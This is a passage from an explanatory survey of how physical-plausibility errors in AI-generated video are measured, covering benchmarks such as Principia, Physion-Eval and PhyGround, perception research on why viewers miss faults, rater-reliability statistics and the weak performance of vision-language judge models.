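Some errors of speed or timing are almost impossible to judge in a single object. If a block slides down a ramp, the viewer doesn't know its mass, the friction or the real size of the ramp, so a wide range of speeds could be right. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, get around this by putting two objects in the same scene. A block on a ramp with angle θ and friction coefficient μ accelerates at

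a = g (sin θ − μ cos θ)

The formula for how a block slides down a ramp doesn't include mass, so two blocks of different mass released together on identical ramps must reach the bottom together, whatever the camera, scale or frame rate.

The benchmark tests eight phenomena, including falling, bouncing, rolling and swinging. Its makers recorded more than 750 videos, discarded those with flaws such as uneven releases, and edited the backgrounds and lighting of some of the rest to reach 529 scenes. A generator receives the first frame and a prompt. Software tracks both objects in the result and calculates two quantities, F₁ and F₂, that should be equal:

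S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

If one block arrives after 1.0 second and the other after 1.5 seconds, the score is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. For two dropped balls, the ratio of the heights should equal the square of the ratio of the falling times. If one ball starts twice as high as the other and they land simultaneously, these two values are 2 and 1, and the score is still 0.67. For projectiles and momentum, the score is the share of scenes in which the right object travels farther.

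The results are poor given how forgiving the formula is. Wan2.2-14B had the highest average (0.419), ahead of Google's Gemini Omni Flash (0.409) and Veo 3.1 (0.379). Gemini Omni Flash scored 0.852 on the sliding blocks but only 0.054 on momentum, where no generator scored above 0.074. All six generators scored around 0.8 on VBench, a widely used benchmark of visual quality.

Two errors can cancel out in this design. If both blocks slide at half the proper speed, they arrive together and score a perfect 1. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also remove videos that get the basic motion wrong, such as when a dropped object doesn't move downwards, before they calculate the scores, so the averages describe only a generator's usable videos and don't show how often it produces one. The tests cover only solid objects, so they wouldn't apply to the rising tea.

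### Possible and impossible videos

*IntPhys 2* tests models that take video as input rather than models that generate it. According to *SPAR*, it uses controlled possible and impossible events to test whether a model can recognize that objects persist, keep their properties, move continuously and stay solid. A model passes if it can tell the impossible version from the possible one.

Comparing two videos is more useful when they differ only in the event being tested. Some models score plausibility by predicting what comes next and measuring how far the video departs from the prediction. *SPAR* gives examples in which the less plausible of two generated videos has the smaller prediction error, apparently because its content is easier to predict. If both videos show the same room, lighting and objects, a difference in prediction error is more likely to come from the event.

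Thozhiyoor and colleagues ran a related test on four VLMs. Nobody can film a violation of gravity, and AI-generated videos of one often have visual glitches that would give it away, so they rendered correct and incorrect versions of their experiments in a physics simulator. Each VLM watched one video at a time, including some real recordings, and answered pass or fail. Gemini 3 Flash was right 66% of the time, and the other three scored between 50% and 55%, when guessing would score about 50%. Gemini 3 Flash judged 89.5% of the spring videos correctly, but only 46.5% of the rolling cylinder videos.

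A VLM that did well on such a test might still judge generated videos poorly. Each simulated scene has one violation of physics and no other flaws, whereas a generated video may have several violations at once, along with glitches that don't violate physics. The test also doesn't measure how well any generator handles physics.

### Whether the rankings agree

*SPAR* scores the same five generators on three benchmarks, a rare direct comparison. One benchmark, PhyGenBench, has 160 prompts, each built around a physical principle, and scores videos automatically. All three columns run from 0 to 100.

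| Generator | Physics-IQ Verified | PhyGenBench | VideoPhy-2, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 40.6 | 62.1 | 59.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 34.8 | 65.8 | 53.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 33.1 | 56.5 | 16.1 |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B | 30.8 | 63.8 | 27.2 |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 18.0 | 60.8 | 22.8 |

Physics-IQ Verified and VideoPhy-2 rank five video generators similarly, putting eight of the ten possible pairs in the same order. Physics-IQ Verified and PhyGenBench agree on only six pairs, close to the five expected by chance. Much of the disagreement comes from Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano, which is third on Physics-IQ Verified and last on the other two. This may be because Physics-IQ supplies the opening frame, so the generator doesn't have to create the scene from text. The PhyGenBench scores are also close together, which makes their order less reliable.

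PhyRubric and Principia have five generators in common and rank eight of the ten pairs in the same order, but they differ at the top. On PhyRubric, Veo 3.1 has a pass rate of 36.2%, against 14.9% for Wan2.2-14B, while on Principia Wan is slightly ahead. Both results could be right, because PhyRubric mostly tests whether a generator can produce the requested event from text, while Principia starts from a picture, drops the failed attempts and measures how accurate the rest are. PhyRubric's result is probably more useful to a studio choosing a generator, and Principia's to a roboticist with a starting image.

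There is less evidence on whether these scores match human judgement. Motamed and colleagues asked five doctoral students in computer science to choose the more physically plausible of two videos, using 25 of the Physics-IQ experiments. The students preferred the real video to the generated one in 197 of 200 comparisons. When both videos were generated, they chose the one from the generator with the higher Physics-IQ score 67 times out of 100. They agreed with the score 88% of the time for the generators ranked third and sixth and 76% for those ranked first and eighth, but only 40% for those ranked fourth and fifth. The score seems able to separate generators ranked far apart, but this small study gives little reason to trust it for those ranked close together.

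Judge models agree with human scores less on physics than on how well a video follows its prompt. On PhyRubric's videos, Gemini 4 Argon's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with human scores for semantic adherence but only 0.31 for physics, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A small model that Chen and colleagues trained for the purpose had similar correlations, 0.61 and 0.32. The judge model released with VideoPhy-2 had a physics correlation of 0.37 on its own benchmark but only 0.23 on PhyRubric's videos.

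Progress since early 2025 is hard to measure because people scored the older videos, while GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored the newer ones. On VideoPhy-2's hard prompts, MiniMax-H3's 59.8% is almost three times Wan2.1-14B's 21.9% in the original study, but some of the improvement may come from a more lenient judge.

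## Why viewers miss faults that are on the screen

Most benchmark scores depend on someone noticing the fault. A viewer of the tea video may be watching the person's face when the spoon goes through the cup, may look straight at the counter without noticing that the kettle has disappeared, or may see the tea rising and find nothing wrong with it.

These misses look the same on a rating form, but viewers need different help with each. An arrow pointing at the cup would be enough to help with the spoon. To help with the kettle, the viewer needs a picture of the counter from before, and to help with the tea, the viewer needs to be asked where the liquid is coming from. An eye tracker, which records where a person looks, can show whether the viewer looked at the fault at all. To learn more than that, a researcher has to ask the viewer what happened, and only then ask whether it was possible.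 For example, a viewer who says that someone must have moved the kettle has noticed the change and accepted it.

### Looking elsewhere

*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people watching five-second clips, half real and half made with Google's Veo 3.1. In the first part, people watched normally and described each clip in a sentence. In the second, they had to say whether each clip was AI-generated.

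Viewers may miss a fault because they are looking at another part of the scene. In one generated clip, a burning stick pops a balloon while one rod on a rotating stand turns into two. People who only had to describe the clip mostly watched the balloon burst and then looked at the remains on the table. People who were checking for AI looked around more widely and spent more time looking at the stand. In another clip, an orange ball rolls quickly across the picture while a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown. People who thought this clip was real had looked more at other parts of the scene. These two examples don't show how often viewers miss faults for this reason.

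People who mistook a generated clip for a real one made more fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) than those who judged it correctly, perhaps because they kept searching and found nothing. Of all the judgements, 66.4% were right, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. But viewers can recognise a generated clip without finding a fault in it, and 15 of the 40 people said they relied on a general impression, such as everything looking too perfect.

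People look at different parts of a video when they watch it again. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 90 people watched each clip twice. Their gaze was closer to the places a computer model predicted would catch the eye on the first viewing than on the second. Participants judged each clip only after both viewings, so the experiment can't show whether the replay helped them find more faults. The researchers also trained a program to predict from eye movements whether people would find a video realistic. It was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 61.4% for a prediction from automatic quality scores. Because the program predicts people's opinions, including mistaken ones, it can't identify the faults they missed.

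People also stop looking too soon when they rarely find anything. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage scans. When tools were rare, people gave up on each picture sooner and missed a larger share of the tools. They missed 7% when half the pictures contained a tool, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

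If the same holds for video, better generators will make the remaining faults harder to catch. For example, a reviewer who checks 1,000 segments, 500 of them faulty, with a miss rate of 7% would miss 35 faulty segments. If only 10 were faulty and the miss rate rose to 30%, the reviewer would miss only 3, but would be more than four times as likely to miss any given one.

### Looking without noticing

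People can look straight at something and not see it if their attention is on something else, an effect called inattentional blindness. In the best-known experiment, *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris showed people a 75-second film of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count one team's passes. Depending on the version, a person in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked through the game for about five seconds. Of the 192 people who watched these versions, 46% did not notice the gorilla or the woman. In a further version, the gorilla stopped in the middle, turned to the camera and thumped its chest, and half of the 12 people who watched it still missed it.

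People can look directly at something without noticing it. Memmert (2006), in *The Effects of Eye Movements, Age, and Expertise on Inattentional Blindness*, tracked the eyes of children watching the gorilla film. Those who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about a second on average, as long as those who noticed it. A rater checking whether a video shows everything in its prompt could overlook a fault in the same way, and eye-tracking data would wrongly suggest that the rater had noticed it.

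Viewers are also bad at noticing changes between shots. In *Failure to Detect Changes to Attended Objects in Motion Pictures* (1997), Levin and Simons filmed two people talking at a table and introduced nine continuity errors at the cuts, such as a scarf disappearing and plates changing colour. Only one of ten viewers reported noticing any change. When they watched again, knowing there were changes to find, they spotted two of the nine on average. In a second experiment, a different actor took over the film's only role at a cut, and about two thirds of the 40 viewers didn't report it.

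The missing kettle is a similar case, because the camera leaves the counter and comes back. Viewers can also miss changes when there is no cut. In *Change Blindness in the Absence of a Visual Disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) made objects in photographs fade in or out or change colour over 12 seconds, and observers missed many of the changes. The face in the tea video changes over 40 seconds, more than three times as long.

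Attention is limited even when people know what to watch. In *Tracking Multiple Independent Targets* (1988), Pylyshyn and Storm showed people ten identical crosses, flashed up to five to mark them as targets, and then set all ten moving at random. When a cross later flashed, people had to say whether it was a target. They were almost always right with one target and more than 85% of the time with five. In later experiments, Pylyshyn (2004) found that people could often pick out the targets without remembering which was which. This suggests that a viewer tracking two identical mugs may not notice if they swap places, and that viewers watching a busy kitchen scene will not track most of the objects in it.

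### Noticing without judging it wrong

A viewer may see an event clearly but be wrong about what should happen. In *Curvilinear Motion in the Absence of External Forces* (1980), McCloskey, Caramazza and Green asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects, such as a ball shot out of a curved tube lying flat on a table. The ball leaves the tube in a straight line, but many students drew it continuing to curve. Over half of the students showed misconceptions of this kind, including many who had taken physics courses.

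*Intuitive Physics* (McCloskey, 1983) describes another common error. If a person drops a ball while walking, the ball keeps the walker's forward speed as it falls, but about half of the students in the study thought it would fall straight down. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a ball dropped from one metre lands about 63 centimetres ahead of the point of release. If a generated video showed the ball falling straight down, the landing point would be wrong by that distance, but about half of viewers could still accept it. The same belief could lead a rater to mark a correct video as faulty.

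These results may exaggerate the problem for video, because drawing a path is harder than recognising one. *Judgments of Natural and Anomalous Trajectories in the Presence and Absence of Motion* (Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson, 1985) found that people were better at picking the correct path for a ball leaving a curved tube when they watched the ball move than when they compared still drawings.

Computer animators want to know how much error an audience will tolerate, because exact physics takes more computing time. In *Collisions and Perception*, O'Sullivan and Dingliana (2001) studied scenes with many colliding objects. They varied the gap between two objects when they rebounded, the accuracy of the rebound, how far the collision was from where the viewer was looking, and the number of similar objects around it. Errors were harder to see away from the centre of gaze and among similar objects.

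Whether viewers notice an error in motion depends on its direction as well as its size. For *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation* (2003), Reitsma and Pollard made controlled changes to the motion in recordings of people jumping. Viewers could detect the errors in general, but they detected errors in horizontal speed more easily than errors in vertical speed, and noticed when a jumper was sped up more easily than when one was slowed down. A rater who scores severity by eye will therefore underestimate some large errors. Neither of these animation experiments fully separates viewers who didn't see an error from viewers who saw it and found it acceptable.

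### How far the laboratory results carry over

Most of these experiments used actors, moving shapes, drawings or photographs. Studies of generated video directly support a few of the findings, and applying the rest to generated video is extrapolation.

| Laboratory finding | Evidence from generated video |
|---|---|
| People watch the main event and miss what happens beside it | Two example clips from Shi and colleagues |
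| People overlook things they are looking at | Extrapolated |
| People miss changes across a cut, or slow changes | Extrapolated |
| People can track only a few objects | Extrapolated |
| People miss more targets when targets are rare | Extrapolated |
| People accept some incorrect physics | Indirect: viewers in *Physion-Eval* did worse on some kinds of physics |

Viewers in *Physion-Eval* were generally better at telling real clips from faulty ones when the clips showed solid objects moving or soft objects changing shape than when they showed light or heat. Judging light and heat may require more knowledge of physics, but their effects may also be less visible, and yes/no answers can't separate these explanations. Viewers also did better on fast-changing scenes, even though fast events are harder to follow, probably because generators make bigger mistakes in them.

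### How many faults ordinary viewers catch

*Physion-Eval* includes the most direct test of whether ordinary people notice violations of physics in generated video. Five generators, including Sora 2 and Kling 2.5, made videos from the first frame and a description of real footage. Some of that footage was first-person, from cameras worn by people working in kitchens, and the rest showed physical events in third person. Sixteen untrained viewers watched silent clips of four to eight seconds, half real and half generated, and made over 12,000 judgements in total. They had to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear physical fault. No viewer saw both the real and the generated version of a scene.

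The test uses a measure called Youden's J, which comes from the evaluation of medical tests:

J = (share of real clips called realistic) − (share of generated clips called realistic)

J is the percentage of real clips that viewers pass minus the percentage of faulty clips they pass. If viewers pass 90% of the real clips and 60% of the faulty ones, J is 30 points. Viewers who guess, or who pass everything, get a J of 0, and perfect viewers get 100. The subtraction is a way to allow for viewers who are strict or lenient, but it can give the same J to groups that judge clips very differently. Viewers who pass 50% of the real clips and 20% of the faulty ones also have a J of 30, although they catch twice as many of the faulty clips as the first group and reject half of the real ones.

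Untrained viewers had a J of 24.9 to 37.1 points for third-person clips, depending on the generator, and 48.4 to 61.8 for first-person clips. *Physion-Eval* concludes that untrained people "reliably detect" physical inconsistencies. That is fair if "reliably" means consistently better than chance. Whether a viewer will usually catch a given fault depends on how many real clips the viewers passed.

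| Share of real clips passed | Faulty third-person clips passed | Faulty first-person clips passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63–75% | 38–52% |
| 90% | 53–65% | 28–42% |
| 80% | 43–55% | 18–32% |

Each share of faulty clips missed in the table is one of three possible pass rates for real clips minus a reported J value. If viewers passed 90% of real clips, they would also pass more than half of the faulty third-person clips from every generator. At 80%, they would miss between four and six in ten. The word "reliably" suits the first-person clips better, though viewers would probably still miss at least a quarter of those.

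Some features of the test made faults easier to detect than in ordinary use. The researchers screened the generated clips and kept scenes with clear faults, so viewers didn't have to find subtle ones. The clips were also short, and half of them were faulty. Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest that people keep searching when faults are that common. But the instruction to pass any clip without a clear fault will have made viewers more lenient.

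J may also measure something other than physics. *PhysicalRealismBench*, from Reka, an AI company that has built its own physics test for VLMs, makes this objection. A real clip and a generated one that share only a first frame differ in many ways, so a viewer could reject the generated clip because it looks artificial. The instructions told viewers to judge physical realism, but people don't always separate that from how artificial a clip looks. If some viewers rejected clips for looking artificial, their J overstates how many violations they noticed.

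The other half of *Physion-Eval* shows how much people can find with training and time. Ninety annotators with degrees in science or engineering completed six training sessions, and the best 38 became senior annotators. Two annotators independently examined each video with slow-motion playback, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. For each fault, the annotators marked the time to a tenth of a second, assigned a category, rated the severity from 1 to 5 and explained what was wrong. They produced 10,990 explanations covering 12,718 generated videos.

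The annotators found at least one fault in 83.3% of the third-person videos and 93.5% of the first-person ones.

| Generator | Third-person videos with a fault | First-person videos with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% |

Annotators found an average of 1.28 faults per third-person video and 1.56 per first-person video. The scenes were chosen because they show a clear physical interaction, so a generated landscape would probably have fewer faults. These rates can't be compared with the untrained viewers' results, because those viewers saw only screened clips. There is no independent list of the faults in these videos, so nobody knows how many the annotators missed.

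### Judge models on the same clips

Ten VLMs also judged the short clips. Their highest J was 19.1 points for third-person clips and 9.8 for first-person clips, below the lowest figures for people. The main problem was that the models called almost everything realistic. Gemini 3.0 Pro called more than 74% of the faulty third-person clips realistic, and more than 90% of the faulty first-person ones. People did much better on first-person clips than on third-person ones, while the best judge model did worse.

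Showing Gemini 3.0 Pro more frames didn't help. On third-person clips by Kling 2.5, its J fell from 13.7 at one frame per second to 10.5 at five and 8.1 at ten, while people had a J of 24.9. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reason longer before answering added two points at most. These models date from around the end of 2025 and newer ones may do better, though the much newer Gemini 4 Argon agreed only weakly with people about physics on PhyRubric.

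Judge models can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and a yes/no test would count that as a success. In one generated video, a piece of ice sprays water without a cause and then grows as it melts. The annotators reported both faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled the video unrealistic because of a shadow that wasn't there, and gave the wrong time.

Reka removes the difference between real and generated footage by rendering each scene twice in a simulator, once correctly and once with a single violation, such as an object vanishing or passing through another. On the full set of 250 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 score of 39.5%. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and is high only if both are high. The test is for models, so it can't show how people would do, but showing people the same pairs would measure what they notice more cleanly than J does.

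Some of the models' failures resemble the human ones. When Reka printed a random number on every frame of a video, the models reported 80% to 100% of the numbers, though they read all of them when given the same frames as separate images. They seem to skip some frames, much as a person misses what happens while looking elsewhere. When an object vanished near the edge of the picture, models often explained the disappearance as the object leaving the scene, even if it hadn't been moving outwards. A person makes a similar mistake by assuming that someone took the kettle.

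### What people report and when they say it happened

Even a fault that a viewer notices may not reach the researcher. Kang, Silva and colleagues (2025) let each rater report at most five artifacts per video for *GeneVA*, a collection of human notes on 16,356 generated videos. They wanted raters to report what a typical viewer would notice rather than scrutinise every frame. A rater who notices nine faults in a video can therefore report only five of them.

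Raters stopped well before the limit. They reported an average of 0.81 artifacts for Sora videos that matched their prompt and 1.59 for Pika videos that didn't, with the other groups in between. The videos may have had few obvious faults, or raters may have experienced what radiologists call satisfaction of search, in which finding one abnormality makes people more likely to miss the next. Whatever the reason, *GeneVA* records the faults that stood out to people, so it isn't the complete list that a fair test of a judge model needs.

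Adding raters helps less than one might expect. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) asked online workers to identify deepfakes, which here means videos of people with altered pictures, sound or both. The workers gave ten judgements on each of 96 videos. The videos came from AV-Deepfake1M, whose clips had a median length of 7 seconds, and the Trusted Media Challenge, whose clips had a median length of 56 seconds.

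| | AV-Deepfake1M | Trusted Media Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated videos missed, individual judgements | 54.7% | 36.7% |
| Manipulated videos missed, majority vote | 72.2% | 44.4% |
| Genuine videos wrongly flagged, individual judgements | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Genuine videos wrongly flagged, majority vote | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Majority voting removed most of the false alarms but increased the misses. If only three workers in ten notice a manipulation, the other seven outvote them. Counting a video as manipulated if even one worker flagged it would have caught 97% of the manipulated videos in the first collection and all of them in the second. But if each worker wrongly flags 22.5% of genuine videos, and the errors are independent, the same rule with ten workers would also flag 92% of genuine videos (1 − 0.775¹⁰).

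Workers who noticed something wrong often couldn't say what it was. When only the sound of a Trusted Media Challenge video had been changed, 72.1% of the workers who flagged it blamed the picture alone, and 1.2% correctly blamed the sound alone.

Workers also marked when the manipulation seemed to occur. To measure agreement, Soprano and colleagues took the median timestamp for each video and counted how many timestamps fell within 5% of the video's length on either side. The typical agreement was 33% for AV-Deepfake1M and 75% for the Trusted Media Challenge. But 5% of a 7-second clip is about a third of a second, while 5% of a 56-second clip is 2.8 seconds, so workers on the longer videos had a much easier target. The calculation also leaves out videos with fewer than three timestamps, which almost everyone missed. And agreement could be high even if workers all marked the wrong moment.

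These percentages are for altered voices and faces, so they may not apply to physical faults such as a spoon passing through china. A single timestamp would also suit some faults in the tea video better than others. The spoon takes 2.5 seconds to pass through the china, so viewers who noticed it would probably mark nearly the same moment. The face changes for 40 seconds, so two viewers who noticed it could mark times half a minute apart and both be right.

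## How reliable human ratings of physical plausibility are

Human ratings can be reliable in three ways. Raters may agree about individual videos, and a ranking of generators may be stable, meaning that it stays the same when different people do the rating. The ratings may also be valid, meaning that raters report the faults that are in the video and no others. Researchers can calculate agreement and stability from the ratings alone, so most studies report one or both. To test validity, they need independent knowledge of what the video shows.

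### How raters can agree and be wrong

The simplest measure of reliability is pairwise agreement, or how often two raters rank the same two videos the same way. Random guessing would give 50% if ties are left out.

Krippendorff's alpha makes an allowance for chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For numerical scores, D_o is usually the average squared difference between scores that different raters gave the same video. D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the study, whichever videos they belong to. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1. An alpha of 0 means that two scores for the same video differ as much as two scores picked at random.

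Split-half correlation measures the stability of a ranking. Researchers divide the raters at random into two groups, rank the generators separately from each group's scores, and compare the rankings, often with Spearman's ρ:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of generators and d is the difference between a generator's two ranks. With eight generators, ρ is 0.98 if one pair of adjacent generators swaps ranks and 0.93 if three separate pairs do.

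Suppose three raters score the physical plausibility of four short clips from 1 to 5, and none of them notices that the tea in one clip is rising by itself.

| Clip | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon passes through the cup | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tea rises with nobody pouring | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Kettle vanishes | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| No fault | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Alpha is 0.92, which is excellent by the usual standards, and the raters agree most closely about the spoon and the tea. If rater C watches the tea again, spots the problem and changes the 5 to a 2, alpha falls to 0.55, although the ratings are now more accurate. A split-half test wouldn't reveal the original mistake either, because if one generator often makes liquids rise by themselves and nobody notices, both halves will rank it too high.

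The choice of statistic can also change the verdict on the same ratings. In a pilot for *Physics Question Scene Graph*, six students rated 50 videos, with three ratings for each. For physics, alpha was 0.543, which counts as moderate, but another statistic, the intraclass correlation, was 0.773, which counts as excellent. The intraclass correlation they used describes the average of three raters, which is steadier than one rater's score. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of about

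kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.543 and k = 3, this gives 0.78, so the two physics figures are nearly the same result in different forms. The students agreed least about physics among the four things they rated, and their scores varied more on videos that broke physical laws, which are the videos that matter most for finding violations.

*MotionInsight* (2026) reports a higher alpha for physical plausibility, 0.743, from 21 annotators with experience in video understanding. They were not necessarily more careful, because alpha also rises when a collection mixes terrible videos with excellent ones, which increases D_e even if the raters' errors stay the same size.

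### How PhyGround collected its ratings

In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to control these ratings. They gave each of eight generators 250 prompts, each with a first frame and a stated outcome, which produced 2,000 videos of about four to eight seconds. Raters scored every video from 1 to 5 on three general questions: whether it matched the prompt, whether events happened in a plausible order, and whether objects persisted. They also scored each video on the two to four physical laws, from a list of thirteen, that applied to it.

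| Domain | Laws |
|---|---|
| Solid objects | Gravity, inertia, momentum, impenetrability, collision, material |
| Fluids | Buoyancy, displacement, flow, behaviour at boundaries, continuity |
| Light | Reflection, shadow |

The 459 raters came from selective universities in North America, and most took part for optional extra credit. Thirty-five were graduate students who had taken university physics. Before starting, everyone went through three worked examples with the scores explained. Raters had to use a desktop computer and watch each video at least once. They didn't know which generator had made each video or what the researchers expected to find.

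Tired raters tend to take shortcuts, such as giving everything a 3, so Lin and colleagues kept the workload to about 12.6 videos per rater, compared with about 1,700 for VideoPhy-2 by their count. They also gave each rater a random selection in a random order, because a mediocre video can look better after a dreadful one. The order can still affect individual scores, but it won't always favor the same generator.

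Quality control then removed 107 raters (23.3%) and kept 352. Most of those removed had given identical or nearly identical scores to everything, or the same score to every question about a video. Lin and colleagues also looked for people who submitted ratings too quickly or never played the videos. They flagged raters whose scores differed from other people's by more than 1.8 points on average, but didn't remove anyone for disagreement alone. This was sensible, because a rater who notices something the others miss will also disagree with them.

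After the removals, each video had about 2.3 ratings on average, and 169 of the 2,000 videos had fewer than two. The remaining raters spent the most time on the videos they disagreed about most, which suggests that those videos were hard to judge and that the disagreement wasn't mainly due to haste.

The prompts probably made agreement easier. Lin and colleagues kept only everyday scenes in which a viewer could see whether the expected outcome had happened without studying individual frames. Raters might agree less about a brief fault in a long scene that is otherwise fine, like the spoon in the tea video.

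### Stable rankings from noisy scores

No generator scored above 3.3 out of 5 overall. Wan2.2-27B-A14B and Veo 3.1 tied at 3.28, and LTX-2-19B came last with 2.56. Of the two tied models, Wan was slightly better with solid objects (3.23 to 3.12) and Veo was much better with fluids (3.65 to 3.18).

Pairwise agreement between raters was 73%. If every pair of videos has a correct order and raters make mistakes independently, each judgement would have to be right about 84% of the time to produce this figure (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). Accuracy could be lower if raters tend to make the same mistakes. The 73% excludes ties, including cases where one rater saw a difference and another didn't.

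The ranking of generators was much more consistent than the individual judgements. Over 100 random splits of the raters, the average split-half correlation was 0.93 for the overall scores and 0.91 for the physics scores, equivalent to about three or four swaps between neighbouring generators in the ranking. Each generator's score is based on about 570 sets of ratings, so a rater who is too harsh on one video has little effect.

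Lin and colleagues also measured how much the generators' scores changed when the group of raters changed. These figures cover only the three general questions, not the thirteen laws.

| Raters used | Average shift in a generator's score |
|---|---|
| A random 30% removed | 0.033 |
| Quality control, from 459 to 352 | 0.059 |
| 100 kept at random | 0.079 |
| 50 kept at random | 0.123 |
| 20 kept at random | 0.204 |
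| 10 kept at random | 0.294 |

With only 20 raters, the typical shift of 0.204 is larger than six of the seven gaps between neighbours in the overall ranking. Many studies of generated video have used fewer than 20 raters, although a small group may be more reliable than this suggests if each person rates many videos.

The shift of 0.033 is less reassuring than it looks, because the 70% of raters who remain are being compared with a group that includes them. The random rows closely follow a standard formula for sampling error:

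shift ≈ 0.94 × √(1/n − 1/352)

Here n is the number of raters kept, and 0.94 is the value that fits the published figures. By the same reasoning, scores from a completely new group of 352 similar people would differ by about 0.07. This difference is still small, but it is more than enough to reverse the order of Wan and Veo, which are 0.002 apart before rounding.

Removing careless raters through quality control changed the scores by 0.059, more than removing a random 30% of raters did, even though it removed fewer people. The careless raters evidently scored the generators differently from everyone else, so adding more raters like them wouldn't have cancelled out the error.

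### A judge model trained on the ratings

Lin and colleagues used the ratings to train a judge model, PhyJudge-9B. They trained it on human scores for seven of the generators and tested it on Veo 3.1's videos. Their main measure is relative bias:

E = |J − H| / H

J is the judge model's average score on one question or law, and H is the average human score on it. E is calculated for each question and law, and the results are averaged. PhyJudge-9B had a bias of 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

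This measure is of little use for assessing scores on single videos, because it compares averages, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose people score four videos 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a judge model scores them 5, 4, 2 and 1. Both averages are 3, so the bias is zero, even though the judge model ranked the videos in reverse order.

A model that gave every video a 3 would also have a fairly low bias. Its bias would be roughly 12% against the average human scores for Veo 3.1, lower than Gemini's or Claude's, but its scores would be useless for finding faults. PhyJudge-9B clearly matches the averages better than that. Judging its accuracy on single videos would require its typical error per video, or the correlation between its scores and people's across videos.

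PhyJudge-9B makes some large errors in the examples that Lin and colleagues print, even though they picked cases in which it came close to the human score on one chosen law. For a Veo video of a worker emptying a bucket into a steel tank, people gave 1.5 for matching the prompt and PhyJudge-9B gave 5. For another video, of a chef pouring from a bowl into a pot, people gave 4 for how the liquid behaves at boundaries and PhyJudge-9B gave 1.

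The chef video also shows why agreement can't establish that ratings are valid. People gave the liquid's flow a 5. Gemini gave it a 1, partly because the bowl stays completely full after a lot of liquid has left it. Lin and colleagues treat this as Gemini's mistake, since human scores are their standard. They may well be right, because Gemini also gave full marks for momentum to a video that was supposed to show a ball being kicked against a fence but contained no kick or bounce. But a bowl that stays full is much like a cup that fills itself, and people can easily miss it. Someone has to look at the bowl again to find out who was right. If the raters did miss it, PhyJudge-9B was trained on ratings from people who overlook such errors.

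### Trained annotators and paired comparisons

*VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 15 trained annotators instead of a large group of volunteers. The annotators practised on pilot rounds of 30 to 50 videos and got feedback from reviewers. They then scored more than 27,000 videos for visual quality, match to the prompt, and physical and common-sense consistency. Reviewers checked 10% to 20% of the work and sent back inconsistent ratings.

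In two trials of 30 videos, agreement between annotators on physical consistency, measured by alpha, was 0.83 and 0.81. All the annotators' scores were within one point of each other for 83% of the videos in the first trial and 80% in the second. The training probably helped, but a high alpha is also easier to get because the collection ranges from blurry early videos to nearly photorealistic ones. Feedback can also teach annotators to share the reviewers' blind spots, which would raise agreement too.

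The workload was very different from PhyGround's. Even if only one person scored each video, the annotators averaged about 1,800 videos each. They saw ten videos in a row from what they knew was the same prompt, with good and bad generators mixed together. This makes it easier to use the scale consistently within a batch, but it can also cause contrast effects, in which an average video gets a high score because the previous one was terrible. PhyGround's random order doesn't deliberately put such videos side by side, but it also makes comparisons harder for raters.

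Some of the final scores combine human and model ratings. He et al. gave Claude Sonnet 4 the annotators' comments, without their scores, and had it score the videos too. When the two scores differed by two points, they used the average, which would apply to about 14% of the 14,853 scores with published differences. When any score differed by three or more points, they rescored the whole entry up to three times and discarded it if that failed. This removes some careless ratings, but it may also discard videos where a person noticed a fault the model missed.

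The annotators wrote a short comment to explain each score, but could leave it out if they gave a 5. *PhysicsLENS* similarly requires raters who give less than full marks for plausibility to describe and label the violation. These comments make reported faults easy to check, but a rater who notices no problem can give full marks without explaining why, which leaves no comment to check for a missed fault.

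Raters don't need a numerical scale if they compare videos directly. For *PAI-Bench*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed people two videos made from the same caption and asked which had better video quality and, separately, which was more physically plausible. People could also call a tie by marking both videos as good or both as bad. For PhysInOne, Zhou, Wang and colleagues had raters rank whole groups of videos without ties.

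PAI-Bench turns the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess. A generator gains points when it wins a comparison, and gains more for beating a higher-rated one. The difference between two ratings predicts how often A will beat B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A generator rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the comparisons between them. The ratings for physical plausibility correlated at 0.857 with PAI-Bench's automatic score for physical plausibility. Like PhyJudge-9B's bias, this correlation is based on averages for whole generators, so it doesn't show that the automatic score is right about any particular video.

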